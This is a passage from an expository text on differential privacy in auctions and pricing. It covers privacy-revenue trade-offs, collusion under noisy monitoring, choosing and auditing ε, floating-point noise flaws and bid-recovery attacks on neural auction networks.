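Nissim and Xiao also describe a compromise for traits that only make people more protective of their data. The surveyor offers everyone the same payment, and the possible error grows with the number of people who decline because their price is higher.

### Selling a transaction along with some privacy

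Chionas and colleagues apply the same trade-off to someone selling access to their own data. On a blockchain, specialized traders called searchers can profit from knowing about other people's pending transactions. In this model, a user auctions the right to execute a transaction and chooses how much to reveal about it first. A larger ε makes the transaction more valuable to searchers but costs the user more. The user wants to maximize

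expected revenue − c(ε),

where c(ε) is the privacy cost in money.

The cost of disclosure works like a production cost. Suppose one searcher's value is spread evenly from $0 to $10 if the user reveals little and from $0 to $20 if the user reveals more. If the lower level of disclosure costs the user $0.50, the best price is $5.25 and the average gain is $2.26. If the higher level costs $6, the best price is $13 and the average gain is $2.45, so revealing more is worthwhile. If the higher level costs $8, its average gain falls to $1.80 and the user should reveal less.

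For several searchers, Chionas and colleagues extend Myerson's optimal auction, which ranks bidders by virtual value (the bidder's value minus an adjustment for what the seller can't extract). Their version also subtracts the privacy cost, then picks the searcher and disclosure level with the highest result. In the example, a searcher with value v gets a result of 2v − 10.5 at the lower disclosure level and 2v − 26 at the higher one.

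If searchers bid on several disclosure levels at once, the payment formula wrongly counts the winner's own bids for other levels as competition. Suppose the only searcher values the lower level at $8 and the higher level at $16. The results are 5.5 for the lower level and 6 for the higher, so the searcher wins at the higher level and pays $15.75. If the searcher bid zero for the lower level, it would pay only the $13 reserve. This problem disappears if the user fixes the level before the auction.

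Chionas and colleagues also propose a descending auction in which the price and the level of privacy fall together. With suitable prices, it achieves at least 63% of the best net gain with one round, 86% with two and 95% with three. They don't test any of these auctions on real transactions, and they assume that users can value their loss of privacy in dollars.

### When buyers hide their past purchases

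The price people put on privacy may depend on what others will do with the information, and hiding it can make them worse off. Pai and Roth describe a model from 2012 in which a monopolist sells to the same customers twice and can't commit to future prices. Customers who buy the first time reveal that they value the product highly, so the monopolist charges them more the second time. If customers can avoid recognition for free, they all do, which helps the monopolist and hurts the customers.

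This is easy to check when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, production is free, and future gains count as much as present ones. If the seller can recognize customers, some will skip the first purchase to get a lower price later. The seller's best response is to charge 0.30 at first, then 0.60 to returning customers and 0.30 to new ones. If customers are anonymous, the seller charges 0.50 both times.

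| Customers | Seller's revenue per customer | Average gain per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizable | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Anonymous | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Each customer still wants to be anonymous while the others are recognizable, because a returning customer who passes as new pays 0.30 instead of 0.60. When all customers are anonymous, the seller no longer has to offer a low first price to those worried about revealing themselves. A model that subtracts vε from each customer's utility, with v fixed and positive, can't represent this effect.

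The result depends on customers planning ahead. Pai and Roth also describe a 2004 model in which one firm can sell its purchase records to another. The firms profit from the sale if customers don't expect it. If customers do expect it, they buy less at first, and the firms may prefer to promise privacy.

### Noise that hides cheating

Hiding what people do also makes it harder to reward or punish them for it. Repeated dealings can support cooperation that would fail in a single meeting, because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation later. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes this way, and most of these theorems hold even if players observe one another imperfectly.

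Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, show that the range of equilibrium outcomes in a repeated game can shrink to almost nothing when the players' information is differentially private. After each round, players see a signal, such as a price or a noisy count of how many people chose each action. Changing one player's action can change the signal's probabilities only within limits set by ε and δ. If ε and δ are small enough for the players' level of patience, then in every round of any equilibrium of the repeated game, the players' actions must be close to an equilibrium of the single-round game.

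The reasoning is simple when everyone sees the same signal and bases future play on it. Let each round's payoff lie between 0 and 1, and let a payoff next round be worth γ times as much as the same payoff now. Cheating can reduce the player's average future payoff by at most e^ε − 1 + δ, because it barely changes the signal. Weighting present and future payoffs by 1 − γ and γ, the threat of retaliation can therefore deter cheating only if the immediate gain is at most

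γ/(1 − γ) × (e^ε − 1 + δ).

With δ = 0, the limits are as follows.

| ε | Largest gain that retaliation can deter, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | no limit below 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.10 |

Suppose a large group of sellers would all benefit from a reputation for quality, but each can save 0.20 a round by cutting corners. If buyers see only a noisy average rating with ε = 0.01, and the sellers' discount factor is γ = 0.9, the fear of losing the group's reputation can't keep any seller honest. If the sellers are very patient, with γ = 0.99, the theorem does not rule out cooperation at the same ε.

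The theorem also requires a player's payoff to depend only on their own action and the signal they see. If the signal is private, no player's action can then have much effect on anyone else's average payoff. This often holds in large markets, where one trader hardly moves the price, but not in a market with two firms. A technical condition requires every signal to be possible whatever the players do, so that no signal proves that someone cheated.

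If players see different private signals, the guarantee must cover all the signals together, including the cheater's own. The result is then slightly weaker, because play in each round need only be close to a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through their private signals.

Pai and colleagues use differential privacy to measure how little the signals reveal about any one player's action, and no one has to add noise to protect privacy. Earlier work by Green and by Sabourian reached similar conclusions for the case where noise makes individual actions invisible. The newer result gives explicit bounds and covers more kinds of games and signals.

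### Hiding bids from a cartel

The same loss of cooperation helps a seller whose bidders are colluding. Suppose ten firms take turns winning a monthly auction for an item worth 1, at a price close to zero, and an outsider wins 30% of the time. A firm that cheats by outbidding the month's chosen winner gains 0.70 on average. With γ = 0.95, the firm's future share of the scheme is worth 1.33, so it won't cheat if the auctioneer names the winner and cheating would therefore end the scheme.

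If the auctioneer hides the winner's name, the chosen firm can't tell whether it lost to a cheating member of the group or to an outsider. If the firms end the scheme after any such loss, its future value to an honest firm falls to about 0.14, and cheating is profitable. Ending it only sometimes after a loss doesn't deter cheating either. Without outsiders, hiding the name would do much less to undermine the scheme, because any unexpected loss would prove that someone in the group had cheated.

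US spectrum auctions began revealing less to bidders to prevent tacit collusion, in which bidders coordinate without an explicit agreement. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts that for more than a decade the Federal Communications Commission published every bid and the bidder's identity after each round. It later released only the highest standing bid for each licence and withheld the rest until the auction ended. The commission also replaced freely typed bids with a menu of amounts and let each bidder withdraw bids in at most two rounds, which limited retaliation. These rules withhold information rather than add noise, so they give no differential privacy guarantee.

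Less disclosure can also slow honest bidders' learning. *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) studies a bidder who learns an item's value only by winning it. It finds that how quickly the bidder can learn to bid well depends on how much the auctioneer reveals about competing bids.

### Does noise ever help the player who adds it?

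*The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Chiu and Hale, 2026) reports that players can sometimes directly lower their own costs by adding noise to their data. Each player in the model controls part of a system, such as a vehicle's position, and has a target for it. The players send data about their positions and targets to a central computer, which calculates everyone's equilibrium strategies. Costs depend on the squared distances from the targets and on the effort of steering.

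If all the weights in the players' cost formulas are positive or zero, noise in the reported targets can't lower anyone's cost. But Chiu and Hale prove that noise can help when a player has a negative weight on some distances, meaning the player benefits from being far from a target. In one two-player simulation, player 1 has a weight of −1 on each of the two distances from its own target. Adding noise to that target with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 lowers player 1's average cost from −4.47 to −6.45. When the weight is +1, the same noise raises the cost from 6.03 to 8.04.

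Most of this gain seems to arise because the cost formula uses the distance to the noisy target, not the true one. The noise has a variance of 1 in each of the two directions, so it adds about 2 to the average squared distance even if the player doesn't move. With a weight of −1, that alone lowers the cost by about 2, which is nearly the whole reported gain. The effect measured against the true target should be very small, because a unit of steering moves a player by only 0.01 in this simulation. The hidden-winner auction is a more convincing example of useful secrecy, but there it helps the seller and hurts the colluding bidders.

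## Checking that a private mechanism keeps its promise

A seller who announces a private auction is claiming that ε is small enough and that the software achieves it. Judging whether ε is small enough takes arithmetic about money and incentives, while checking the software takes tests, proofs and a complete list of what observers can see.

### Choosing ε

Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, noted that researchers had tested private methods with values of ε from 0.01 to 7, often without explaining the choice. They propose putting a price on the risk. Let E be the harm, in dollars, that a person expects from a study's results even without taking part. Taking part multiplies this expected harm by at most e^ε, so the extra harm is at most

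(e^ε − 1)E.

An organizer who pays this amount to each of N participants needs a budget of at least (e^ε − 1)EN. Everyone receives the same payment because the right amount for each person could depend on private data. ε must also be large enough, given the number of participants, for the results to be accurate. Sometimes no ε satisfies both the budget and the accuracy requirement.

In the paper's example, an organizer with $30,000 wants to estimate the share of people who have some trait, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. About N = 20,000 participants and ε = 0.0083 are enough if E is at most about $182. But if smokers fear a $1,274 rise in their insurance premiums, and think there is a 20% chance that the insurer will find out they smoke even if they don't participate, their E is about $255, and no combination of ε and N meets both the budget and the accuracy target.

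A seller can use the same method in the earlier digital-goods auction with 10,000 bidders and ten prices. Suppose bidders' values are now spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the prices run from $10 to $100. The best price, $50, earns $250,000. A bidder's gain from the auction is between $0 and $90, so by the earlier formula, lying can gain a bidder at most $90 × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). Suppose also that E is $20 for every bidder and that the seller pays the compensation.

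| ε | Most a bidder can gain by lying | Average revenue loss | Revenue loss limit, 95% probability | Compensation for all bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.45 | $10,000 (4%) | $106,000 (42%) | $2,010 |
| 0.02 | $0.90 | $4,990 (2%) | $53,000 (21%) | $4,040 |
| 0.05 | $2.25 | $1,410 (0.6%) | $21,200 (8%) | $10,250 |
| 0.1 | $4.50 | $130 (0.05%) | $10,600 (4%) | $21,000 |
| 1 | $41.59 | less than $1 | $1,060 (0.4%) | $344,000 |

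The sum of the average revenue loss and the compensation is lowest, at about $9,000, when ε is close to 0.02. If E were $2 instead of $20, the best ε would be about 0.075. The best ε therefore depends heavily on E, which the seller can only estimate.

A seller who doesn't want to estimate E can choose ε by capping the values in the other columns. Suppose no bidder may gain more than $2.50 by lying, and the 95% limit on lost revenue must be at most 10% of the best revenue. Any ε from 0.043 to 0.055 meets both conditions. With only 1,000 bidders, the revenue condition requires an ε of at least 0.43, which would let a bidder gain up to about $19 by lying. No ε then meets both conditions, so the seller has to relax one or find more bidders.

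General guidance allows much larger values of ε. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on testing whether data are anonymous, summarizes the final NIST guidelines by Near and colleagues. An ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection, and values below 1 are considered reasonable. Many organizations have used values between 1 and 20, but those near the upper end don't always protect people in practice. These are rules of thumb about privacy, so an auction that relies on ε to keep bidders honest may need a smaller value. At ε = 1, the table's limit on the gain from lying about an item worth at most $100 is $41.59.

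In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) choose ε by first limiting what an observer may learn. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a firm bid above $80, and the seller wants to keep the rival's final belief below 15%. The odds may then rise from 1/9 to 3/17, a factor of 1.59, so ε can be at most ln 1.59, or 0.46.

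NIST's draft guidelines (2023) put ε at the top of a pyramid, above the choice of neighbouring inputs, the correctness of the algorithm, the security of the system and access to the original data. A fault in any lower layer can make a small ε meaningless. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) likewise argues that the definitions of neighbouring data and of an output deserve more scrutiny than the value of ε.

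### Tracing every output

An auction has outputs besides its price. The following table lists the outputs a reviewer should trace if the observer can see them and the guarantee is meant to protect one bidder's report.

| Output | How it can undo the guarantee | How the fault shows when one bid changes |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The seller computes it from the exact bids, or corrects a private price after looking at the bids again | Some prices appear with one set of bids and never with the other |
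| Winner list | Everyone on the list bid at least the price | At the same price, a bidder's name is always on the list in one case and never in the other |
| Each payment | An exact payment depends on other people's bids | The winner is the same, but the payment differs by a fraction of a cent every time |
| Refusals | The seller cancels the sale or rejects bids by a rule that uses the exact bids | One set of bids leads to cancellations and the other doesn't |
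| Timing | The computation takes longer for some bids than for others | The outcomes match, but the running times differ |
| Later rounds | The seller uses the same bids again with fresh noise | Each round passes alone, but the average over many rounds separates the two cases |

The seller can fix these faults by telling bidders their results privately, basing cancellations on a noisy total and counting that total towards ε, and setting a limit on ε for all rounds together. The seller must also either add separate noise to payments or keep each payment between itself and the bidder.

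In the permute-and-flip method, the number of coin tosses depends on the bids, so anyone who can time the computation learns something about them unless the seller always announces the price at a fixed hour. Suppose there are ten possible prices. If they all earn about the same, the first toss usually lands heads and ends the process. If one price earns far more than the rest, the seller needs 5.5 tosses on average.

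NIST warns in its draft that exact figures released elsewhere can also undo the guarantee. For example, if a later report gives the exact revenue, anyone who knows the price can work out exactly how many units were sold.

The description of a mechanism can itself reveal private data. *Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that whoever releases the data also publishes the mechanism and its guarantee, so that outsiders can check them, and that neither depends on the private data. A seller who picks ε after looking at the bids violates the second assumption.

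### Running the mechanism on two sets of bids

A reviewer who can run the software can look for violations directly.

1. Choose two neighbouring sets of bids. Good choices change one bid as much as possible and put the others where that bid matters most, such as at a near tie between two prices.
2. Run the mechanism many times on each set, with new random numbers every time, and record everything an observer would see.
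3. Use some of the runs to find an outcome that is much more common with one set than with the other.
4. Count how often that outcome occurs in the remaining runs.

The last two steps need separate runs because, among many possible outcomes, some will differ noticeably by chance.

Suppose the seller claims ε = 0.1, and a price of $50 occurs in 300 of 1,000 runs on one set of bids and in 200 of 1,000 on the other. The ratio is 1.5, and ln 1.5 is about 0.41, so the estimated ε is at least 0.41. It could be higher, because another outcome or another pair of inputs might give a larger ratio. The standard error of the logarithm is

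√(0.7/300 + 0.8/200) ≈ 0.08.

Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a lower limit of 0.27 with 95% confidence, so the claim of 0.1 fails. If the claim were true, a difference this large would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

The same test can be described as a guessing game. An observer guesses that the first set of bids is the true one whenever the price is $50. This guess is right in 30% of the runs on the first set and is a false alarm in 20% of the runs on the second. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, give the standard limit for such guesses. With a false alarm rate of α, an observer can recognize the first set with probability at most

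min{e^ε α, 1 − e^−ε(1 − α)}.

At ε = 0.1 and α = 20%, this is 22.1%, well below the observed 30%.

Smaller violations take many more runs to find. If the true ratio corresponds to ε = 0.15 instead of the claimed 0.1, and the outcome has a probability of about 20%, the reviewer needs roughly 32,000 runs on each set to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference.

### Why passing proves nothing

Testing can disprove the seller's claim, up to sampling error, but can't prove it, because a test covers only the inputs and outcomes the reviewer tried. Suppose the seller claims ε = 0.1 but the code uses 0.5 by mistake. In the digital-goods auction with 1,000 evenly spread bidders, raising one bid from $45 to $55 changes the chance of a $50 price from 85.9% to 87.3%. The ratio of these two probabilities implies an ε of only 0.02, so a reviewer who looks only at this price would pass the mechanism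 no matter how many times they ran it.

Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a bug publishes all the bids in one of every 100,000 runs on average, a test with 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of never seeing it. If a fault never appears in 1,000 runs, its probability could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Testing is harder when the mechanism is a model trained on past customers' data, because each run may require retraining it. A test that takes less computation checks whether an attacker can tell which customers' records the seller used. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* calculates what such a test can detect with 1,000 records and an attack that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. The attack has to flag at least four records before the result differs from chance. For a 95% chance of reaching four, about seven records have to leak, even if the attack catches every leaked record.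 If it catches only a tenth of them, about 68 have to leak.

The reviewer can test how sensitive the attack is by planting artificial records before training. If the attack misses even records designed to be easy to find, its failure to find real ones is little evidence of privacy. Such tests give a lower bound on ε, while a correct proof gives an upper bound.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every pair of neighbouring inputs and every outcome, and a computer can check its steps. Gilles Barthe and co-authors have developed tools for this since about 2012. Their method compares two runs of a program on neighbouring inputs and pairs their random draws. If the true counts are 412 and 411, for example, a draw of z in the first run pairs with z + 1 in the second, so both runs publish the same number. With Laplace noise, the densities of the two draws are within a factor of e^ε of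 each other. The software then checks that the whole program's total privacy loss never exceeds the stated ε.

In 2015, Barthe and co-authors verified several auctions with a related method, which checks incentives by comparing a run in which a bidder reports the truth with one in which the same bidder lies. The method suits mechanisms that use privacy to obtain honest bids, because the same tool can check both privacy and incentives.

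A machine-checked proof applies to a mathematical description of the program. The description usually treats the noise as an exact real number and omits the program's running time. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that implementation mistakes have weakened privacy even at small values of ε.

### The flaw in computer-generated noise

In 2012, Ilya Mironov found that ordinary implementations of Laplace noise break the guarantee. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with about 16 significant digits, so the noise can take only certain values, with gaps between them. Suppose a program can produce noise of 0.37 but not 1.37, and the auction house publishes a count of 412.37. The true count could be 412 but not 411. An observer who knows the program can therefore rule out one of two neighbouring inputs, so no finite ε holds. The real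 gaps are too small to see in a chart of the noise, so an observer has to examine the last digits of the published number.

Mironov's repair draws the noise more carefully, rounds the result to a coarse grid and keeps it within fixed limits. The grid step is the smallest power of two at least as large as the noise scale. For a count with noise of scale 10, the step is 16, so rounding moves the result by at most 8. Mironov proved that this version satisfies differential privacy with a slightly larger ε. The proof doesn't cover simply rounding an ordinary noisy number to the nearest cent.

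Another repair avoids floating-point numbers by using noise that takes only whole-number values. But *Are We There Yet?* (2021) found that the running time of a program that uses this noise can reveal how large the noise is, so an observer who can measure the time can partly undo the noise. The same paper extended the floating-point attack to Gaussian noise, including the noise developers add when training machine-learning models. A researcher's blog post, *Why Floating-Point Numbers are Leaking Your Data*, adds that the exponential mechanism has had timing weaknesses too.

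These faults are a good reason to use an established software library. A reviewer should still ask which version of the noise the library uses and whether outsiders can measure how long it takes to run.

### An attack on neural auctions

*Neural Auctions Compromise Bidder Information* (Stein, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests how much an auction's results reveal when a neural network sets the rules. Nobody knows the revenue-maximizing auction for most sales of several items to several bidders, so researchers train networks to approximate it. With two bidders, two items and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's network earned 0.882 on average, compared with 0.833 from selling each item in its own optimal auction.

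The attacker knows the network and sees what share of each item every bidder received and what each paid. The attacker starts with random guesses of the bids and keeps adjusting them until the network's results match the observed ones. Stein and colleagues counted a bid as recovered if the guess was within 0.02 of the true bid.

| Auction | Bids recovered by an outsider | Rivals' bids recovered by a bidder |
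|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 78% | – |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 93% | 85% |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 78% | 83% |
| 2 bidders, 3 items | 26% | 91% |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | 54% | 83% |

Random guessing would recover about 4% of the bids. With two bidders and two items, an outsider could recover about 19% from separate optimal auctions for each item. The network reveals more because its results contain many exact numbers. In the same setting, the attacker sees four shares and two payments and has only four bids to find. If a share is a chance of winning and the seller announces only the winner, the attacker has less information.

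As a defence, Stein and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the network's scores before it converts them into shares. Because the noise comes before the conversion, the shares of an item never add up to more than one, and no bidder pays more than their bid for what they receive. With two bidders and two items, noise with a standard deviation of 1 cut the recovery rate from 93% to about 10% and revenue by just over 0.5%. Adding enough noise to reduce the attacker to random guessing cost about 20% of revenue.

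The fall to 10% shows that the noise defeats this particular attack. Stein and colleagues did not calibrate the noise to a differential privacy guarantee, and they describe their attacker as relatively naive.

A stronger attacker can exploit the payments. The defence, as described, adds noise only to the shares, so each payment is still an exact fraction of the bidder's reported value for those shares. Suppose a bidder receives half of an item and pays 60% of its reported value for that half. A bid of 0.8 then leads to a payment of 0.24, and a bid of 0.7 to a payment of 0.21. An observer who knows the other bids and sees the shares can therefore use the payment to rule out many possible bids with certainty. This is the payment fault from the list of outputs, and because of it no finite ε holds, however much noise the seller adds to the shares.

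A reviewer also has to check which data a privacy claim covers. Stein and colleagues point out that developers can train these networks on artificial bids, which need no protection. But the network can still expose the bids in every real auction it runs. Reusche and Della Penna avoid this problem by treating training and sale as one mechanism, since their network learns from the same bids it then uses to sell the items.

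No later study appears to have repeated the bid-recovery attack on newer neural auctions. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) examines trained networks and finds features that raise or lower revenue and the gain from lying, but it does not study privacy. In theoretical work, *Differentially Private Mechanism Design via Quantile Estimation* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) designs single-item auctions that aim for high revenue under a pure ε guarantee, for bidders whose values may follow different distributions.

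### No known auction with a published ε

No auction house, exchange or online shop appears to have published an ε for a working auction or pricing system. The known large deployments of differential privacy are mostly for publishing statistics or collecting data on software use. A company could be using a private pricing rule without saying so, but outsiders would then have no claim to check.

A published ε can make a privacy guarantee look weaker than it is. For the 2020 US Census population data that states use to draw electoral districts, the Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Taken alone, that pair places almost no limit on what an observer could learn. Terada and colleagues show that much of this apparent weakness comes from converting another form of the guarantee into a single pair of numbers. For an observer who accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the original guarantee is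 as strong as pure differential privacy with ε = 4.25, so the observer could recognize the true case at most about 70% of the time. With a 5% false alarm rate, the equivalent ε is 2.94, but the limit rises to about 95%. A seller who publishes an ε should therefore also publish the original form of the guarantee, so that bidders can do this calculation themselves.
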